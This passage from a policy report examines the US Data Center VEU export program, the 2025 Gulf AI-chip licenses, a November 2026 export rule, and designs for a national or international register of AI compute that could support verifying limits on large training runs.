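The best explanation is probably that operators could get chips more easily through individual licenses, which BIS let them keep using. The largest buyers in the Gulf did so with help from their governments.

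Applying for the Data Center VEU still required diplomacy, because BIS wanted assurances from the applicant's government. Once the two governments were talking, they could agree on a quantity of chips directly. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes the Saudi AI agreement as part of a $600 billion economic package. A company included in such a deal has little need for the VEU, a small program run by an interagency committee.

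BIS may have preferred licenses too. With a license, it can approve 35,000 chips, see what happens and then decide whether to approve more. To get the same control under the Data Center VEU, it would have had to write a limit into the approval letter.

This explanation could become weaker as the Gulf projects grow. G42's press release describes a planned AI campus of 5 gigawatts. A rack of 72 GB300 chips, a recent Nvidia model, uses roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 chips need about 68 megawatts before cooling, less than 1.5% of the campus's planned power. At 35,000 chips per license, G42 would need more than 70 licenses to fill the campus, which would make a single standing authorization much more attractive to the company.

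### The Gulf licenses

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could receive the computing power of 35,000 GB300s, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. Two months earlier, Microsoft had received licenses for chips at its own data centers in the Emirates. Particle.news' *Microsoft, G42 Unveil 200 MW UAE Data Center Expansion* reports that these licenses covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, including some GB300s.

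These figures are for different chips, so converting them to TPP makes them easier to compare. A GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000.

| Company and country | Approved equivalent | Approximate TPP | In H100 SXM modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, United Arab Emirates | 60,400 A100s | 0.3 billion | 19,000 |
| G42, United Arab Emirates | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion | 133,000 |
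| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 35,000 GB300s | 2.1 billion | 133,000 |
| Total | | 4.5 billion | 285,000 |

Nvidia uses the name "GB300" for a module with two AI chips and an ordinary processor, but people often use it for one of the AI chips. The table's figures are based on one chip per GB300. If Commerce meant the whole module, the G42 and Humain figures double and the total rises to about 8.7 billion.

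The term "equivalent" is also ambiguous, because the conversion between chips depends on the measure used. By TPP, 60,400 A100s are equivalent to about 5,000 GB300 chips. By speed on 16-bit numbers, which are common in AI training, they are equivalent to about 7,500. A researcher who knows only the A100 figure can't tell how many chips Microsoft could install.

All of these are permissions, so they don't show how many chips have arrived. They also leave out earlier licenses and any that the companies did not announce.

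#### What the companies have to report

Commerce made the Gulf approvals conditional on G42 and Humain meeting security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not say what the reports had to contain. BIS might receive anything from a monthly list of serial numbers for each building to a short annual letter.

This makes it hard to say how much information the government lost because operators did not use the Data Center VEU. BIS could have copied the program's inventory, customer list and usage report into the license conditions. It could also have asked for the site-by-site count that the 2024 terms lacked. If it did either, it may know more about the chips in Abu Dhabi than it would have learned through the program.

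The public knows less about where the chips are because individual licenses have no equivalent of Supplement No. 7. Outsiders depend on press releases and news articles, which may give a quantity without an address.

### Countries where most buyers need no license

Most allied countries are outside the program because ordinary buyers there need no license. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule removes the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which BIS never enforced, and restores the earlier requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

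As a result, BIS has little regular information about chips in countries such as Germany. If a manufacturer ships servers from Taiwan to Frankfurt, there is no US export filing, license or report under the Data Center VEU. BIS can still ask companies for their records, but it has to know which companies to ask.

### The five countries added in November 2026

Until November 2026, a company could generally send AI chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a license too. The new rule requires a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

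A large exception to the license requirement covers chips going to companies that are based in the United States or have their ultimate parent there, "provided certain reporting requirements are met". Microsoft could therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, but a Malaysian cloud provider would need one to do the same.

BIS's summary of the rule does not list the contents of these reports. They could contain anything from a quantity and a country to a full list of serial numbers and buildings, so they may not resemble the data-center inventories, which are also called reports.

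According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor must report, meaning whoever supplies the chips. BIS will therefore learn what suppliers delivered but not what their customers installed, unless it also requires suppliers to follow up with those customers.

These reports could still fill two gaps in the October 2024 system, because they cover direct shipments from the United States and sales within a country. If a distributor in Kuala Lumpur sells 500 servers to an American company's Malaysian subsidiary, the distributor has to report the sale.

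The rule may also have made more operators eligible for the Data Center VEU. If the 2024 wording is in force again, the Malaysian cloud provider can now apply, because its chips need a license. American companies in the five countries have less reason to apply, because reporting is easier than going through the committee. New applicants would more likely be local companies, or foreign ones from countries such as Japan and France.

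### Data centers with Chinese customers

The November 2026 rule contains another license requirement that applies worldwide. It covers controlled AI chips going to a data center that the supplier knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show online shoppers.

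The threshold is low for a modern data center. Three racks of GB300s, or 216 chips, come to about 13 million TPP. A data center in Frankfurt could rent 700 of the older H100 modules (about 11 million TPP) to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, but not 1,000 (about 16 million).

An operator can't necessarily avoid the requirement by dividing the chips between buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If the Frankfurt operator provides 8 million TPP there and another 8 million from Paris, it is over the threshold if the sites are linked but may not be if they are separate. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers, so the rule could change how companies build their networks.

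The requirement also covers chips already delivered. An operator that later starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company needs a license, even if it did not buy the chips from the original exporter. Data centers that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and BIS could still change the threshold.

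BIS may now receive applications concerning data centers in Germany or Japan, which the Data Center VEU did not cover, and these would be useful for counting chips. But the applications will come from an unrepresentative group of data centers, because a site with no Chinese customers has nothing to apply for under this requirement, even if it has 100,000 chips. A site with only 300 GB300s might have to apply if it rents them all to a company in Shenzhen.

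### The covered share of compute abroad

The Data Center VEU has no known approvals, so it covers 0% of the AI computing power outside the United States. It missed the three Gulf approvals, which alone allow about 4.5 billion TPP for three companies in two countries. The total abroad is much harder to estimate from export records. Adding up the licenses would leave out the many chips that went to countries where exporters didn't need one, and would include some chips that suppliers have not delivered yet.

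A few authorizations could have covered many chips. If BIS had approved the ten applicants it expected, and each had received as many chips as BIS allowed G42, together they would have had about 21 billion TPP, equal to 1.3 million H100 modules. In some countries, one authorization might have covered most of the market. SemiAnalysis described the Emirati data-center market in 2025 as still largely dominated by G42. Authorizing G42 could have given BIS a fairly good picture of AI computing power in the Emirates, but it would have provided no information about Germany or Japan.

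## Whether the reports could become a register of compute abroad

Although no data center appears to have joined the program, its reporting requirements could serve as a model. BIS could require the same information from operators that get their chips in other ways, and other governments could require it from data centers in their own countries. Together, the inventories in these reports would form a register of installed compute, a maintained record of how many AI chips of each type are in each data center and who controls them.

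The idea of registering AI chips is older than the data-center program. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, which appeared before the 2024 US election, called registration "immediately feasible" but warned that BIS might not have the money to enforce it and that Congress was unlikely to pass it. Researchers have since published more detailed registry designs, some with thresholds and deadlines.

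### What the register would have to record

A register needs a clear unit, because the "items" in the October 2024 reports could be cards or servers. The definitions in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would help. An AI chip sits on a circuit board called an accelerator, a server contains several accelerators, connected servers form a cluster, and a data center hosts one or more clusters. An operator could report the number of chips in each data center, along with the server models so that an inspector knows what to look for. The form would still need a rule for whether a GB300 module counts as one chip or two.

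The most complete published list of fields comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have each government list the location, type and quantity of its AI chips, their serial numbers where available, and interconnects, the links that carry data between chips. Governments would update the list at least every 90 days, about twice as often as BIS asked for reports.

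The two BIS texts would have supplied some of these fields:

| Field | Which text would supply it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Both | Sister companies may be left out |
| Site | 2025 clause | Possible loophole for countries that are not close allies |
| Owner of the chips | Neither | Operators can lease chips |
| Chip type | 2025 clause | "H100" does not identify the version |
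| Number of chips | 2025 clause | The 2024 inventory could count servers as single items |
| Installation status | 2025 clause | BIS did not define "installed" |
| Date of arrival | 2024 reports | No quantity for each delivery |
| Date of the count | Neither | Only the filing deadline is fixed |
| Losses | 2025 clause | The operator could invent them |
| Uses and customers | 2024 reports | No unit or period |
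| Serial numbers | Neither | Identical chips can be swapped |
| Interconnects | Neither | The 2024 application asked only for a general explanation of the network |
| Common format | Neither | BIS would have to convert the data |
| Routine independent count | Neither | BIS could inspect but did not have to |

The 2025 clause comes much closer to a register, but the two texts combined would still leave out six fields. Most of these would take little work to add. BIS could publish a spreadsheet with fixed columns, including one for serial numbers.

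Recording the owner would prevent double counting. Suppose a finance company in London owns 50,000 chips that a Malaysian operator runs. If the form does not specify who should report the chips, both companies might report them, or neither might. The simplest rule is that the operator reports the chips and names the owner.

All operators should also count their chips on the same day. If one operator counts on 1 June, sells 500 chips on 10 June, and the buyer counts on 30 June, the register will list those chips twice.

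Reported losses would need to be verified, since an operator that has sold chips illegally can claim to have scrapped them. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes using export licenses to keep track of every high-end AI chip, similarly calls for "verified decommissioning".

Independent counts would cost the most. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of this work, although no accreditation system exists yet. They also explain why an auditor should not rely on labels. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had set up fake servers with real-looking serial-number stickers to replace machines already smuggled to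 China. An auditor who only compared the stickers with the register would have found nothing wrong.

### Depth and reach

The table shows how much the register contains about each site, not the share of all chips abroad that it covers. The 2025 clause had more detail about each site than the 2024 inventory, but neither covered any chips abroad.

Reach is the product of three shares:

reach = *E* × *P* × *C*

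- *E* is the share of AI chips outside the United States that are in eligible destinations.
- *P* is the share of the chips in those destinations that belong to participating operators' data centers.
- *C* is the share of the participants' chips that they report correctly.

Each share applies to the group left by the previous one, so multiplying the shares gives an exact result. The calculation works best with a measure of computing power, such as TPP or H100-equivalents, because in a count of chips an old A100 would count as much as a GB300.

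The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 10 million H100-equivalents abroad, of which 4 million are in eligible countries. Participating operators have 1 million of those and correctly report 900,000. The register's reach is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.90, or 9% of the compute abroad.

| Change | Calculation | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.90 | 9% |
| Participants make no errors | 0.40 × 0.25 × 1.00 | 10% |
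| Every country becomes eligible | 1.00 × 0.25 × 0.90 | 22.5% |
| Every operator in the eligible countries participates | 0.40 × 1.00 × 0.90 | 36% |

In this example, low participation is the main limit. Even if BIS spent its whole budget inspecting the participants, it would add only one percentage point. The third row is also optimistic, because an operator in Germany doesn't need the license that the program waives and would have little reason to join.

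A second problem with voluntary entry is that the participants are not a random sample. An operator that plans to sell chips to a smuggler can stay out, so an analyst cannot assume that other data centers resemble the participants. Better reports would not fix this. BIS would have to make reporting a condition of getting something operators need, most obviously the chips themselves.

*C* can also be lower than it looks. If operators leave out 50,000 real chips and report 50,000 they no longer have, the total will be right but 100,000 entries will be wrong or missing. Those errors would be acceptable in a register used to estimate a country's computing power, but not in one used to find smuggled chips.

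### Three ways to reach more data centers

BIS could attach the report to individual licenses, host governments could require it under their own laws, or countries could agree to exchange declarations.

| | Individual licenses | Host-government rules | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Conditions that BIS sets | Each country's own law | A treaty and national laws to carry it out |
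| Who must consent | The companies that accept the license | The host government, including to any sharing of data | Every member government |
| What stays uncounted | Chips that need no license, and smuggled chips | Chips in countries without the rule, and possibly government sites | Small clusters, secret sites and non-members |
| Likely workload | Hundreds of reports a year for BIS, plus inspections | A reporting office in each country | A new international body with its own inspectors |

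#### Individual licenses

BIS could start soonest with reporting conditions on export licenses. Commerce already made the Gulf approvals conditional on reporting, and BIS could issue a rule setting standard terms for many licenses at once. It similarly used a rule in January 2026 to set new criteria for applications to export certain Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

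Avellar and Grunewald propose extending the data-center program's inventory logs and twice-yearly reports to other companies. They point out that license applications and export filings record cumulative shipments, not the chips now on site, and that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. They describe the data-center reports as something BIS "already does". The regulation they reviewed did require the reports, but BIS has not put that requirement into practice.

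Each operator should file one report rather than one for each license, because that would be simpler. With a report for each license, an operator with 12 licenses would file 24 reports a year, and some might cover the same servers. The operator's report should cover all its controlled AI chips, as the 2025 clause did.

In the invented example, suppose operators that own 80% of the chips in eligible countries apply for at least one new license. Reach rises to 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 29%, which is three times the voluntary figure but still leaves out most chips abroad.

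The paperwork seems manageable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 operators with an average of four sites each reported twice a year, and that each report took two working days to review. BIS would receive 600 reports a year and need about six analysts to review them. Visiting a tenth of the 1,200 sites each year would mean 120 inspections. That equals 6.5% of the end-use checks BIS completed in fiscal year 2025, but counting chips in a large data center takes much longer than an ordinary check. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the administration requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close its resource gap. They suggest an online system in which language models review much of the paperwork.

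BIS would also need data to compare with the operators' reports, some of which could come from chip production. A rule in the Federal Register (2025), *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, increased reporting on chip factories' newer and riskier customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reports connected with "authorized" chip designers. BIS can therefore require regular reporting from the supply chain by rule, but these quarterly reports presumably leave out established designers such as Nvidia, whose chips matter most.

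##### Dependence on US policy

Licensing records don't cover sales to countries where buyers don't need a license. In March 2026, the Commerce Department was considering a draft rule that would require US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The controls then covered roughly 40 countries, according to Capacity's *Washington AI Nvidia chip rules could threaten digital sovereignty*.

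If licenses covered 90% of the chips abroad, reach in the invented example would increase from 29% to 65%. But BIS withdrew the draft rule before issuing it, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

US license requirements may not last, which is a serious objection to building a register on them. In less than two years, BIS has abandoned one worldwide license requirement and dropped the draft of another. If BIS removes a license requirement, it also loses its easiest way to demand reports. Chips would move during a gap of a few years, making the register much less useful.

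Congress could make the duty more stable by writing it into law. One related bill, the Chip Security Act, aims to stop the diversion of US chips and was still before Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). But a law against diversion would not necessarily create a register, and Congress could later repeal it. Compatible records kept by several governments would be better protection against a change of policy in Washington.

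##### Buying chips outside the system

Operators that dislike the terms could buy chips that the United States does not control. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that strict US terms could push countries toward open-source AI and alternative technology led by China. It notes that Malaysia, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted, was on track to become the world's third-largest data-center country by 2026.

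For now, the alternative supply is small. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. The estimate puts US production at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a recent Nvidia chip), so Huawei would produce roughly 70,000 to 140,000. Feith also says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's. An operator is unlikely to accept much weaker chips, which may also be hard to get, just to avoid filling in a form twice a year.

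It might do so to avoid a cap on its purchases or a ban on its largest customer. The objection is therefore much stronger against the AI Diffusion Rule as a whole than against its chip count, which BIS could keep without the caps. The objection could also grow stronger over time, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls would lose leverage if chip production became less concentrated.

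Smuggling is already a larger gap. On a campaign page, the Center for AI Safety gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced AI chips smuggled to China in 2024. Scher and colleagues think the total is probably between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. Such a wide range is a good argument for a register. Smugglers would not report their chips, but investigators could compare the register with sales records to see which chips were missing.

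#### Host-government rules

Unlike BIS, a host government can require reports from every data center in the country, whatever chips the center uses and whoever sold them, and can send inspectors without another government's permission.

Having the host government collect the reports would also be easier to reconcile with its sovereignty. Many governments would object to a US agency keeping a detailed list of the computers in their country, particularly if the agency could use it to help decide who gets more. The host could instead keep the company records and give the United States only what the two governments had agreed to share.

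*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something similar for a group of allied states. Chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers to a registry, and each state-of-the-art chip could have a unique digital ID. In effect, this would extend export controls from recording sales to tracking individual chips. The governments could also exchange "limited, aggregated information" about data centers and cloud computing jobs. The paper suggests starting with working groups to decide what data centers should report.

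Sharing only national totals would help protect company secrets but make the data harder to check. If Saudi Arabia told BIS that it had 200,000 AI chips, BIS could compare the figure with known shipments to the country, but it could not tell which data center was responsible for a shortfall. Totals would not always protect secrets, either. In the United Arab Emirates, where one company dominates the data-center market, anyone who knew the national total would have a good idea of that company's holdings.

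A reasonable compromise would be to publish totals only for groups of countries, let the host keep the detailed records, and allow joint inspections when shipments and inventories do not match. BIS already holds confidential business information from license applications, so the need for secrecy is more a reason to restrict access to the register than to forgo it.

The United States could use chip supply to persuade governments to take part. Under the March 2026 draft, exports of 200,000 chips or more could have required the foreign government to invest in US data centers or give security assurances, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026), which cites Reuters. Those assurances could have included a national inventory.

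BIS took a more threatening approach in the November 2026 rule, warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new license requirements. Threats may persuade a government to pass a reporting law, but they are less likely to make it report honestly on its own data centers.

##### Choosing a threshold

Governments would also have to agree on which data centers are large enough to report, and published thresholds differ widely. Scher and colleagues would register any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, so three eight-H100 servers in the same building would be enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a global compute registry in its plan for pausing AI training and mentions 10^20 operations per second as a typical figure in regulatory proposals. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 101,000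 chips, more than 6,000 times the threshold Scher and colleagues propose.

A data center with 100,000 H100s would not have to register under the higher threshold, while a university laboratory might have to under the lower one. A threshold of about 1,000 H100-equivalents seems like a sensible place to start, because a relatively small number of large facilities hold most AI chips. Governments could lower it once the system worked.

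*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates registration for regulatory reporting as "currently deployable". That seems right for the technology, since a basic register is only a database. It is harder to get 20 governments to use the same definitions and keep sending data after an election.

#### An international agreement

A treaty could cover countries that would never report to BIS, including China. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would have 120 days to submit its register. A government would have to give at least 14 days' notice and get approval before moving AI chips, even within its own country, and inspectors could watch the move.

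This demands far more than a Data Center VEU, and every participating government would have to consent to it. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council, and each could veto decisions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

A treaty would also require the United States to declare its own chips. As an export control agency, BIS mainly collects reports on chips abroad, but other countries would hardly accept permanent monitoring of their data centers if the United States, the largest buyer of AI chips, disclosed nothing. The 2025 clause would have given BIS a small start, because universal holders would have had to count their US chips too.

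Arms control offers some precedents for the secrecy problem. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and must protect the industrial secrets it learns. If nuclear rivals could share the locations of their missiles, it should be possible to exchange the addresses of data centers, most of which are much harder to hide.

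The difficulty of finding undeclared chips depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their schedule reflects this:

| Time after the agreement starts | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
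| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

The first two deadlines are realistic only if governments have already done most of the work. Officials would check declarations against sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell. BIS could supply some of the same evidence for chips sold under export controls.

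*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic about existing records. It discusses a "census" of existing chips, based on chip makers' records and any government registries, and expects very high coverage because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips and must keep records for export control. It suggests setting the threshold fairly low, without giving a number, because a registry would be cheap to manage.

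Those records would help list the large buyers, but the census would still need operators' inventories to show where the chips are now. The paper also acknowledges that governments could make companies falsify records, and that nobody could rule out secret government data centers.

### Supporting a limit on large training runs

An agreement to limit AI training would need some kind of register. Otherwise, a developer could show inspectors one data center that followed the rules and break them in another. *Ohgood a coordination body for compute governance* describes an earlier proposal by Shavit that called for a "chip-owner directory" for this reason.

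BIS's own *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* (Supplement No. 10) briefly barred approved companies from training the most advanced AI models outside the close-ally countries without permission. Fine-tuning was allowed if it used no more than 25% of the original model's training operations. Companies also had to keep logs of usage. But they did not have to report training runs as part of the chip count, and BIS never enforced any of these terms.

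#### Uncounted chips

A training limit requires much greater reach than a statistical estimate. The time needed to finish a run is:

time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization)

Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations. They assume that an H100 performs 8-bit operations at 50% of its peak speed, so 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in about 28 hours and 100,000 in less than three.

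In the invented example with 10 million H100-equivalents abroad, a register that reached 99% of them would still miss 100,000. It would be excellent for estimating each country's computing power, but it could not rule out a prohibited run if the missing chips were in one place.

The missing chips would be much less useful for training if they were spread across thousands of offices and laboratories, so the size of the largest cluster the register could miss matters more than the percentage of chips it misses. But distance between chips is becoming less of an obstacle to training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training could let several sites with around 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. They therefore recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding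 secret data centers.

The twice-yearly reports would also be too slow. A company could install 10,000 chips in July, finish a prohibited run in two days and sell the chips before the next inventory. Inspectors would need notice of each transfer and continuous monitoring of the largest sites.

#### Registered chips

A chip's location does not show whether it is training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a record of what its chips do and a verifier checks part of it, for example by rerunning some of the work. The operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

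To rule out even one run over the draft treaty's limit in a 30-day month, the operator of a data center with 10,000 H100s would have to explain about 96% of its chip-hours. The data center has 7.2 million chip-hours in that month. If the operator can account for 95% of them, the remaining 360,000 are enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 operations at the speed used above, which is over the limit.

The 2024 usage report could not support this calculation, because BIS did not require operators to give chip-hours.

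Another approach is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Servers training a model together must exchange far more data than servers answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. Inspectors would need to know how the chips were connected, so the interconnect field belongs in the register.

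A complete shutdown would be easier to verify than a training limit, because inspectors could check whether the chips had power. But the draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, so most data centers would stay on and inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from prohibited training.

#### Legal authority and preparation

BIS has a weaker legal basis for regulating how customers use chips than for asking where the chips are. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. The November 2026 rule narrows that position for data centers that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier deployments of this kind "contestable". A general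 limit on training, including by French or American companies, would probably need a new law and an international agreement.

Even with both, BIS's reports could not by themselves verify a limit. They would leave out China, and most versions would also leave out the United States. Most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries. The reports could still save inspectors time in other countries. Scher and colleagues want governments to know about every cluster above 1,000 H100-equivalents before an agreement takes effect, so that inspectors can go to the largest sites on the first day. With an up-to-date list of buildings, operators and chip counts, inspectors would know where to go and how many chips to expect.
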